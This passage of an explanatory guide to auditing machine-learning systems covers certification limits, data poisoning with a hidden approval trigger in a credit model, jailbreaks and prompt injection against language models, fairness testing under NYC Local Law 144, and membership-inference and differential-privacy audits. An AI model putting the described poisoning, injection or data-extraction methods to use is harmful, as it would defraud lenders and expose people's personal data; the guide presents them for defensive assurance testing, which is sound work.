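The guarantee has other limits. It applies to the smoothed classifier, so the client has to use the voting procedure for every decision. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time this takes the method's main weakness. A certificate also covers only one input, and the stable answer it guarantees may be wrong. A small radius doesn't cover changes such as rotating a photograph, which alter many values by a lot. The method doesn't suit the credit model well, because adding random noise to a field such as someone's job makes little sense.

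Rounding errors in software can break a guarantee that is mathematically sound. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a program can calculate a radius that is slightly too large. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) showed this for other kinds of certificate. The researchers searched just inside the calculated radius for changes that altered a neural network's answer. There should have been none, but they found them in up to 15% of attempts. Subtracting a small safety margin doesn't reliably solve the problem, so they propose arithmetic that tracks the possible rounding error.

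### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

A poisoning attack may aim to make a model worse in general or to plant a hidden trigger, often called a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern. Suppose the data supplier in the earlier table adds false records in which florists with very poor credit histories and incomes ending in 37 always repay. The model might learn to approve anyone who matches that description, so the supplier's accomplices could get approved by entering those details on their applications.

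The laboratory can test how vulnerable the training process is by poisoning a copy of the training data. It adds a known number of false records, retrains the model and measures how many are needed to change the model's decisions. The University of Melbourne developed its tools for contaminating training data with this sort of assurance testing in mind. One intended use is fraud detection, where criminals who know that a system is monitoring them may change their behaviour to mislead it. The test requires access to the training data and software, and it shows only what an attacker could do, not whether an attack has already happened.

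To check whether the training data has already been poisoned, the laboratory can trace where the records came from and who could have altered them. It can also train a second model without one supplier's records and examine the cases on which the two models disagree. With white-box access, it can search for a single small change to the input that turns many unrelated refusals into approvals, since such a change rarely exists for an unpoisoned model.

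Black-box testing is much less likely to find a trigger. If the form lists 500 jobs and incomes can end in any two digits, a random application has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of matching the florist pattern. A test set of 2,000 random applications has about a 4% chance of containing a match, and the laboratory would need about 150,000 for a 95% chance. Near misses may give no clue, because an income ending in 36 gets an ordinary decision. If a match did turn up, it would look like one more wrong approval from a model that already makes 45. A laboratory with only black-box access should say in its report that it can't rule out a hidden trigger.

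### Language models

Attacks on language models come in two main kinds. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to provide harmful information it should refuse to give. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make it take actions its user never asked for. Developers add defences against both, including extra training and filters that check the model's inputs and outputs.

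These defences have followed the same pattern as those for image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and co-authors, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against attackers who adapted to each one and had plenty of computing power. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority. Those earlier tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated searches. A fixed list is a poor test because an attacker who can read the system's replies and revise the next attempt learns where the defence fails (*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, 2026).

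*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most security evaluations of agents use a fixed attack strategy, and that most don't report how often a defence blocks legitimate activity. The survey gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 40% of legitimate behaviour. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, that defence would stop 95 of the 100 attacks in every 100,000 requests and block nearly 40,000 legitimate ones.

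Language models are also harder to test than image classifiers. A computer can check whether a colour value moved by more than 8 levels and whether the label is wrong, but someone has to judge whether a paragraph of advice is harmful. *Position* (2025), subtitled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argues that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Independent researchers have broken more than 50 published defences of earlier models, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), but large language models are so expensive to attack thoroughly that fewer outsiders may have the means or incentive to do it.

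A credible test by an assurance laboratory gives skilled attackers full details of the defence, lets them see its responses and revise their attempts, and runs the same defence on ordinary requests to count false alarms. The report should state how many people took part, for how long, and how much computing they used, because finding no successful attacks in an afternoon with a standard list of attacks is much weaker evidence than finding none after a month of work by specialists.

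## Testing for bias between groups

The credit model gets 92% of its decisions right, but group A makes up nine-tenths of the test set, so that figure mostly describes group A. The laboratory tests for bias by measuring the model's performance on each group separately and comparing the results. To do this, it needs to know each person's group, which can mean collecting sensitive data that the lender would otherwise have no reason to hold.

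| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,800 | 200 |
| Repaid their loans | 1,142 (63.4%) | 98 (49.0%) |
| Approved by the model | 1,080 (60.0%) | 90 (45.0%) |
| Good payers refused | 97 of 1,142 (8.5%) | 18 of 98 (18.4%) |
| Defaulters approved | 35 of 658 (5.3%) | 10 of 102 (9.8%) |
| Approved applicants who repaid | 1,045 of 1,080 (96.8%) | 80 of 90 (88.9%) |
| Correct decisions | 1,668 of 1,800 (92.7%) | 172 of 200 (86.0%) |

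### Three ways to compare groups

The simplest measure is the ratio of selection rates, which compares how often each group gets the favourable answer:

ratio = share of group B approved / share of group A approved = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

The pass mark was 0.80, so the credit model fails, although six more approvals in group B would have been enough for it to pass. The calculation doesn't use repayment records, so the laboratory can also run it on applicants whom the lender's staff refused, but it can't separate wrongful refusals from justified ones. The lender could reach 0.80 by approving six more people in group B who then defaulted, which would cost it $30,000 and leave six people with debts they couldn't pay.

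Error rates do take repayment into account:

false negative rate = good payers refused / all good payers

false positive rate = defaulters approved / all defaulters

The equalised odds standard requires both rates to be the same in every group. The credit model refuses 8.5% of good payers in group A and 18.4% in group B, so a good payer in group B is more than twice as likely to be refused.

Calibration within groups means that a stated probability is equally reliable whichever group a person belongs to:

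P(repaid | stated probability *s*, group A) = P(repaid | stated probability *s*, group B) = *s*

For a model that outputs only yes or no, the nearest equivalent is equal precision. The credit model's precision is 96.8% in group A and 88.9% in group B. Both are above the 83% the lender needs to break even, but an approval is less reliable in group B.

Even a model that made no mistakes would fail the 0.80 pass mark, because it would approve 63.4% of group A and 49% of group B, a ratio of 0.77. The laboratory fixed the mark before testing, so it should still report a fail, but it should explain this limitation of the mark beside the result. It should also ask why the repayment rates differ. For example, if the lender had charged group B higher interest, that might have caused some of the defaults.

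### The four-fifths rule

The 0.80 mark comes from a rule quoted in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). Under this rule, US federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many workplace civil rights laws, calls it "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio below 0.80 is a reason to investigate, but a higher ratio doesn't prove that a tool is fair.

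The rule can be misleading when selection rates are very high or very low. If a lender approved 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio would be 0.92, which passes, even though the second group's refusal rate was five times as high. If an employer hired 1% of one group and 0.7% of another, the ratio would be 0.70, which fails, even though the difference was three hires per thousand applicants. A laboratory should therefore report the rates as well as the ratio.

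The rule is part of the law on disparate impact, which is also in dispute. Under this law, a hiring practice can be unlawful because of its effects on a group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes that the Trump administration is attacking this protection. Burrows wants to keep it because it forces employers to show that a screening tool measures what the job requires.

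### Small and overlapping groups

The lender agreed a 90% pass mark for accuracy over all applicants, but a reader will probably also want to know whether the model reaches it for group B. The measured accuracy for that group is 86%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 91%. Because the interval includes 90%, the test can't show whether the model reaches the mark. If the measured accuracy stayed at 86%, the laboratory would need to test about 290 people from group B for the whole interval to fall below 90%.

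The ratio of 0.75 is similarly uncertain, with an interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.88. The model fails because the pass mark of 0.80 applies to the measured ratio, but its true ratio could be higher than that. The evidence of a gap in wrongful refusals is stronger. The difference between the groups is 9.9 percentage points, with an interval of about 2 to 18, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The interval is wide because group B's rate is based on only its 98 good payers, not all 200 members.

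Overlapping groups are smaller still. Suppose 50 people in group B are over 60, and the model is right about 43 of them. Its accuracy is again 86%, but the Wilson interval now runs from 74% to 93%. In a group with only ten good payers, the model could approve all ten and still have a true rate of wrongful refusal as high as 26%. The laboratory should describe such a result as "too few people to tell", because "no bias found" would suggest that the sample was large enough to detect bias.

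Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. Two sexes and seven ethnic categories make 14 combinations. If the laboratory tested each one separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, it would have about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests were independent. The four-fifths rule can also mislead, because it compares every group with the one that has the highest rate. If that were a tiny group that did well by chance, all the others would look badly treated.

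When a group is small, the laboratory should ideally collect more records from it, as it might for any rare kind of case. It should also decide before testing which groups to compare, and check any unexpected gap on new data.

### Why the measures can conflict

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that some of these measures can't all be equal across groups that differ in prevalence, the share of people who are truly positive. For a group of *N* people with prevalence *p*, let FNR and FPR be the false negative and false positive rates, and PPV the precision.

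1. There are *Np* true positives in the group, and the model finds *Np*(1 − FNR) of them.
2. For each one it finds, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. With a precision of 0.6, for example, six correct answers come with four wrong ones.
3. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who are truly negative gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

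Fixing precision and the false negative rate therefore leaves no freedom over the false positive rate, which rises with prevalence. Here are two groups of 3,000 people, each with a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3:

| | Prevalence 0.2 | Prevalence 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 600 | 1,200 |
| Correctly flagged | 420 | 840 |
| Wrongly flagged | 280 | 560 |
| Truly negative | 2,400 | 1,800 |
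| False positive rate | 11.7% | 31.1% |

Chouldechova wrote about tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica had reported that one of them, COMPAS, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white defendants. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates.

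The forced gap can be small. With a precision of 0.95 and a false negative rate of 0.05, the same two prevalences give false positive rates of 1.3% and 3.3%. A perfect model would have no gap. Improving the model can therefore shrink the gap, and a laboratory that accepts small differences may find a model that comes close to equality on every measure.

Another reply is that unequal error rates are not necessarily unfair. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that even a perfectly fair predictor could violate most of the statistical criteria, though not calibration within groups. For example, a lender might know everyone's exact chance of repaying and approve anyone at 83% or above. In one group, half the people have a 95% chance and half have a 5% chance. In another, half have an 85% chance and half have a 60% chance. The lender would refuse 5% of the people who would repay in the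 first group and 41% in the second, despite using the same cut-off and making the best possible predictions.

I find this convincing as an objection to requiring equal error rates in every case.

But real lenders have to estimate those chances, and they may have poorer information about some groups than others. A gap in error rates can show where better data would help. The prevalences are also only as accurate as the records used to calculate them. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, its recorded reoffending rate will be too high.

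The lender can't blame the credit model's disparities on the trade-off in the impossibility result, because the model is worse for group B on precision and on both error rates. If the model had the same precision and false negative rate in group B as in group A, the formula would give group B a false positive rate of 2.9%, lower than group A's 5.3%. Group B's measured rate is 9.8%.

### Bias tests for language models

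For a language model, testers often use paired prompts. For example, they take a job application, change only the name or stated sex, and compare the model's answers. Suppose the answer changes in 50 of 1,000 pairs, with 35 changes favouring men and 15 favouring women. If changes were equally likely to favour either sex, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Names are an imperfect signal because they can also suggest age or social class.

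Other tests ask questions that invite a stereotyped answer. The BBQ benchmark, for example, asks who is strong when there is no way to know. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) combined BBQ with three other tests in an evaluation of 121 language models. One of the three has the model predict people's income and occupation, and checks whether the predictions vary with characteristics such as sex or race. Another checks for unnecessary gendered words in neutral contexts, and the last checks whether the model favours particular ideologies. A model's fairness score is the simple average of its four test scores. Among the 20 models with the best overall results, fairness scores ranged from 58.9 to 79.0 out of 100.

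An average like this is hard to interpret because a preference for an ideology and a tendency to underestimate women's incomes are different faults. The scale can also mislead. For some tests, Deniz and colleagues calculate the score as 1 minus Cramér's V, which measures how strongly group and outcome are associated, from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Higher scores therefore mean less bias. The credit model's approvals would score 0.91, even though the model fails the four-fifths rule. The score is this high partly because group B is small. With the same approval rates and equally large groups, it would be 0.85.

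It is unclear whether such scores predict how a model treats people in use. Desai and colleagues compared safety benchmarks and found that pairs with the same stated target, such as bias, often ranked models in unrelated orders. This gives some reason for doubt, because two benchmarks that rank models so differently can't both be good predictors of the same behaviour.

Even an audit of a tool's real decisions can miss discrimination. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. This could happen if an audit combines results for different jobs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs, and a tool selects 60% of the men and 40% of the women for warehouse work, but 40% of the men and 60% of the women for office work. The ratio of the lower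 selection rate to the higher is 0.67 for each job, but 1.0 when the jobs are combined. A laboratory should therefore report each role separately. It should also test a language model on the client's own task, with realistic documents and the cut-off the client will use.

### New York City's mandatory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. Employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, Mayuga (2025) told a city council hearing as head of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. An independent auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish very low ratios and still comply.

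Few employers have published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for them from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices (3%). Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city.

These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said it didn't. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which an outsider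 who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

The published results may also be unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer's lawyers might prefer a fine of up to $1,500 a day to publishing evidence that someone could use in a discrimination suit.

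Gerchick and colleagues later gathered 116 audits, every one they could find up to early November 2024, and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure, because each audit reports many ratios and needs only one low one to count. They also found serious weaknesses in the data:

- 83% of the audits lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants, and several lacked it for most of them.
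- 16% of the audit reports used "test data" instead of records from real hiring. Some of the data consisted of scores from a random number generator, which reveal nothing about the tool.
- Employers can pool their data with that of other companies using the same tool, so a published audit may contain little or nothing about the employer that posted it.

Even small amounts of missing data can matter. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest possible ratios by assuming that everyone of unknown background belonged to the group in question. If the credit model's test set had 40 more applicants of unknown group, and all 40 belonged to group B, that group's approval rate could be anywhere from 90/240 to 130/240, depending on how many of them were approved. The ratio could then be from 0.63 to 0.90. In the hiring audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme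 assumption. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest.

The law also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Leaving out small groups avoids publishing unreliable numbers, but it gives applicants from those groups no information.

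For tools that give candidates a score, auditors compare the share of each group above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that this can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose two groups of 100 people each have 50 above the median, but one group has 16 of the top 20 scores. The audit would report a ratio of 1.0 between the groups' shares. If the employer interviewed only the top 20, the ratio between their interview rates would be 0.25. The researchers work for Holistic AI, a company that sells such audits.

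Enforcement was weak in the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called enforcement "ineffective". City officials had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The auditors also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate and better handling of complaints.

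The department has since gained a larger budget and a more aggressive commissioner, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now, before the department contacts them.

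## Testing whether a model leaks personal data

A model can reveal personal data even if nobody ever steals the database it learned from. Testers look for three main leaks:

- Membership inference is working out whether a particular record was in the training data, which can be very sensitive if the records came from, say, an HIV clinic.
- Extraction is recovering the training data itself, such as a customer's address that a chatbot absorbed from old emails.
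- Disclosure in use is passing on information that someone supplied after training. For example, a bank's chatbot might read one customer's file and repeat parts of it to another.

Attribute inference, which recovers part of a record, falls between the first two attacks. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes it as a stronger attack than membership inference, which it describes as the most general form of leakage. Someone who knew everything about a borrower except their income could guess it by trying different incomes and seeing which one made the credit model most confident about the borrower's true outcome.

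### The likelihood-ratio attack

Models tend to be more confident about records they trained on. The simplest membership attack therefore flags a record as training data if the model gives the right answer a high probability. This attack can wrongly flag records that are easy to predict. Almost any credit model would be confident about a borrower with a high income and no debts, whether or not that person was in its training data.

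Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, dealt with this by estimating how the model would treat each record in both cases. Their likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, works as follows:

1. Train many comparison models in the same way as the target, on random samples of similar data, so that half of them include the record and half don't.
2. Ask each comparison model for the probability *p* it gives to the record's correct answer, and convert this to a score, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). These scores roughly follow a bell curve, whereas the raw probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1.
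3. Calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores from the models that trained on the record ("in"), and do the same for the models that didn't ("out").
4. Get the target model's score *s* for the record and compare the heights of the two bell curves at that point:

Λ = *N*(*s*; μ_in, σ_in²) / *N*(*s*; μ_out, σ_out²)

5. Flag the record as a member if Λ is above a threshold, which the tester sets high enough to keep false alarms rare.

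Suppose a borrower with an unusual job repaid a loan. Comparison models trained on this person's record typically give them a 95% chance of repaying, a score of 2.94. Models trained without it typically give 80%, a score of 1.39. Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the credit model gives 94%, its score is 2.75 and Λ is about 39, meaning that this result is about 39 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it wasn't. For the borrower with a high income and no debts, the two curves would nearly coincide and Λ would be close to 1.

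The same comparison models can serve for every record, because a random half of them train on each one. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 for most of their experiments, which is practical for a small model like the lender's but not for a large language model. A version that takes less computation uses only models that didn't train on the record. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it found at most 20% fewer members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) suggests treating a high ratio of test loss to training loss as a warning sign, which takes even less computation. The ratio was strongly related to the attack's success.

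LiRA assumes that the attacker has the person's full record and knows the correct answer, which here is whether the person repaid the loan. Anyone who knew that a person had repaid would already know that they had borrowed from the lender, so a real attacker would often have to guess the outcome. The attack also needs the model's probabilities. The attacker learns less if the lender releases only "approve" or "refuse", but could learn more if the lender also explains each decision.

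### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The second has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but the first exposes one person in a thousand, while the second is practically useless.

They therefore recommend reporting the share of members that an attack finds at a very low false alarm rate, meaning the share of non-members it wrongly flags. The choice of metric made a large difference in their tests on a model that classifies small photographs:

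| Attack | Average accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence threshold for every record | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| An earlier attack that targets unusual records | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The simple threshold has higher average accuracy than the earlier attack, but its successes come from identifying non-members. Of the 1% of records it ranked as most likely to be members, only 48% actually were members.

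To run LiRA on the credit model, the laboratory needs non-members that resemble the members. The 2,000 test applicants are a poor choice because the model trained on earlier borrowers, and the attack might only detect that incomes have risen since then. Suppose the lender randomly chose 10,000 of 20,000 earlier borrowers for training and still has the records of the rest. If the attack flags 100 of the 10,000 members and 10 of the 10,000 non-members, it finds 1% of members at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

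Of the 110 people the attack flagged, 100 were in the training data, even though its average accuracy was 50.45%, close to guessing. That proportion depends on what share of the people checked are in the training data. If only 1 in 100 were, a million checks would include 10,000 members and produce 100 correct flags and 990 false ones, so about 9% of flags would be correct.

The laboratory should also check which groups the 100 people belong to. If group B makes up more than its share of them, the total understates the risk to that group. A scientist at NIST says small groups tend to stand out more in data and may need more protection.

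### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the effect of one person's data on a release, which for a model is the result of training. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one person's data is missing from one of them. A training procedure *M*, which must include some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*:

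Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely any result can become when one person's data is added. If δ is zero, a result can become at most 1.11 times as likely at an ε of 0.1, 2.7 times at an ε of 1, and about 22,000 times at an ε of 10, which is a very weak limit.

The number δ (delta) allows for rare failures and must be tiny. If the lender picked one of its 10,000 borrowers at random and published that person's whole file, it could still satisfy the definition with a δ slightly above 1 in 10,000.

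Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how they train the model. At each training step, the software calculates how each record in a random batch would change the model. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together with random noise and updates the model with the result. The size limit stops an unusual borrower's record from having an outsized effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains. This usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

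NIST has written a guide to evaluating claims of differential privacy, SP 800-226. NIST (2023) reported in the draft a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many organisations have used values between 1 and 20, but NIST warned that those near the top of this range don't always provide meaningful privacy, and called the choice of ε an open question. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) completed the final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, which NIST says uses more precise language.

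A laboratory also needs to check the unit of privacy, meaning what counts as one person's data. The draft calls this more important than ε in many ways. Suppose the lender's guarantee has an ε of 1 but covers only a single loan. For a borrower with five loans, ε is 5, and the limit rises from 2.7 times to about 148 times. ε also adds up across repeated releases. If the lender retrained its model on the same borrowers every month, with an ε of 0.5 each time, the total after a year could be as high as 6.

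Even a strong differential privacy guarantee doesn't prevent every unwelcome inference. The credit model might learn that florists often default and then rate a florist who has never borrowed from the lender as a higher risk. Differential privacy allows this because the model could have learned the pattern without that person's data. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything else the lender publishes from the same records.

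### Using an attack to audit a guarantee

The definition of differential privacy applies to every possible set of results, including the set of models for which a membership attack answers "member". When the person's record was in the training data, the probability of that answer is the attack's true positive rate (TPR). When it wasn't, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR), or false alarm rate. Putting these into the definition gives:

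TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

and therefore

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

For the credit model, with a negligible δ, ε is at least ln(0.01 / 0.001), or about 2.3. The same formula shows why a low false alarm rate matters. An attack that found 60% of members at a 40% false alarm rate would have much higher average accuracy but would show only that ε is at least 0.4.

The figure of 2.3 ignores sampling error, which matters because the false alarm rate is based on only ten people. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes a standard correction, which is to use the unfavourable end of the confidence interval for each error rate. This gives a true positive rate of 0.81% and a false alarm rate of 0.18%, so ε is at least about 1.5.

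The lender never claimed its model was differentially private, so this result doesn't contradict any claim it made. If it had claimed an ε of 1, the audit would be strong evidence of a mistake in the mathematics or the software. It would not be conclusive, because the calculation treats the 20,000 records as separate experiments even though they were all tested on a single trained model.

### Auditing with one training run

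The traditional way to avoid that problem is to train the model hundreds of times, with and without a chosen record, but this is often too expensive. Steinke and colleagues showed how to get a valid result from a single training run. The auditor prepares a set of test records, called canaries, and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor scores every canary, guesses that the highest-scoring ones were included and the lowest-scoring ones were left out, and makes no guess about the rest.

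If the training is differentially private with a negligible δ, the chance of a correct guess is at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

For an ε of 1, each guess has at most a 73% chance of being correct. Steinke and colleagues proved that the probability of reaching any given number of correct guesses is no higher than if every guess were an independent trial with that chance of success. Suppose the auditor gets 90 of 100 guesses right. A success rate of 73% would almost never produce that result. With 95% confidence, the true rate is at least 83.6%, so ε is at least about 1.6.

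Steinke and colleagues tested an image classifier with a proven ε of at most 4 and measured a lower limit of 1.8. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. A better attack can raise the lower limit, and *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) reports limits up to three times as high in some cases. But *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that for some algorithms, one-run audits seem unable to reach the true value, however many canaries the auditor uses.

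The method also requires the developer's cooperation, because the canaries have to go into the training data before training. A laboratory that receives a finished model can't use this method unless the developer is willing to train again.

### What attacks and proofs can show

As with evasion attacks, a privacy attack can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it is safe. In the image classifier audit, the true ε could be anywhere from 1.8 to 4, and the audit alone couldn't rule out a value of 10.

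A mathematical proof gives an upper limit on leakage, but only for the training procedure and unit of privacy that it assumes. If a programmer forgets to add the noise at one step, the proof no longer describes the software. The NIST draft therefore strongly recommends well-tested software libraries over home-made code. If the lender proves a guarantee for single loans but advertises it as protection for customers, the proof doesn't support the claim. A laboratory should ask for the proof, check that it covers the right unit, and then attack the model to look for mistakes.

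### Flawed benchmarks for language models

Many researchers have claimed to detect whether a given text was in a language model's training data. To test such a claim, they need texts that were in the data and similar texts that weren't. Developers often keep their training data secret, so researchers have assembled both sets afterwards, commonly by treating old texts as members of the training data and new ones as non-members.

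Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that this makes the test too easy. They built "blind" attacks that looked only at the texts and never consulted a model. On all eight published datasets they examined, the blind attacks did better than the best reported membership attack. Three of the results were:

| Dataset | False alarm rate | Members found by the best reported attack | Members found by the blind attack |
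|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia pages) | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg (books) | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |

The members in WikiMIA come from before 2017 and the non-members from after the start of 2023, so just checking the dates in the text was enough to identify 52.3% of members. Shortening the gap helps but may not remove the problem. When researchers compared scientific papers from February and March 2023, the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain certain terms, including "GPT-4".

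These results mean that the reported scores are not evidence of a leak, although they don't prove that the original attacks detected nothing. *SoK* (2024) found the same flaw in six datasets and recommended random selection instead, for example by setting aside test documents before training or inserting unique random sequences.

*FiMMIA* (2025) found the same flaw in most of the newer text and image benchmarks it examined, with severe differences between members and non-members. It found LAION-MI mostly unaffected, although a blind attack by Das and colleagues had outperformed the best non-blind attack on it. Both findings could be right, because *FiMMIA* tested for differences across the whole dataset, while the blind attack exploited a few unusual captions.

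*OLMo-Detect* (October 2026) measured how much a biased benchmark can distort the results. It scored each attack by AUROC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. When the researchers switched between a controlled benchmark and a biased one, each attack's largest change was between 0.09 and 0.42. A change of 0.42 is most of the gap between guessing, which scores 0.5, and a perfect score of 1. A tester can't correct for the bias by lowering every score, because on one set of mathematical texts it raised one attack's score by 0.29 and lowered another's by 0.31.

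*CheckMIABench* (2026) provides cleaner sets of members and non-members for two families of open models, and checks them with blind attacks. A laboratory should run the same check on any dataset it uses, and discard the dataset if a blind attack succeeds.

### Stronger attacks on language models

Most attacks on language models leave out the comparison models that make LiRA effective, because training them takes so much compute. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether the weak results were due to the attacks themselves. They trained more than 4,000 comparison models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and chose members and non-members at random from the same collection of web text.

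When the researchers trained the target models on each document once, as is common in large training runs, LiRA's AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, which is clearly better than guessing but weak. Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable. Repeating documents increased the risk. For one small model, AUROC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers trained it twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

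These numbers offer limited reassurance because the models were tiny by current standards. AUROC is also an average, so the score could be low even if the attack identifies a few documents with near certainty.

Membership may also be the wrong thing to measure for text. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) points out that a document outside the training data often shares many phrases with documents inside it. If a customer's complaint is in the training data and a lightly edited copy isn't, a lab learns little about the customer's privacy by classifying the copy as a "non-member". The paper suggests checking instead whether a model leaks identifying details or reveals that it was trained on a particular person's texts.

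### Testing for extraction and disclosure

To test for extraction, a laboratory can give a language model the beginning of a training document and check whether it writes the rest. The test that exposed leaked benchmark questions worked in a similar way. With personal data, the laboratory has to distinguish memorization from guessing, because a model may complete an email address with "gmail.com" even if the address was not in its training data.

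Canaries solve this problem if the developer will insert them before training. The laboratory could plant 100 invented customer records, each with a random six-digit code, and later prompt the model with each record except its code. A guess has a one in a million chance of being right, so even one correct code would be strong evidence of memorisation. Some records should appear several times, since real customer data often contains duplicates.

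A membership test can't replace an extraction test. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attack could identify a document as part of the training data and how easily they could extract it from the model.

Disclosure in use needs a different test because the information was never in the training data, so differential privacy in training does not protect it. The laboratory can give a bank's chatbot the file of an invented customer and then, posing as someone else, ask for the details directly, indirectly and over several turns. It should test the whole system, since the software may fetch the wrong customer's file. It should also check that customers can still get their own information, because a chatbot could pass the leak test by refusing everyone.

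Published privacy scores may combine several of these problems. Deniz and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 21.7 points lower on privacy than its predecessor, despite scoring 3.8 points higher overall. But their privacy tests also measure how closely a model's judgements about privacy match people's, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model leaks more.

### When the law treats a model as anonymous

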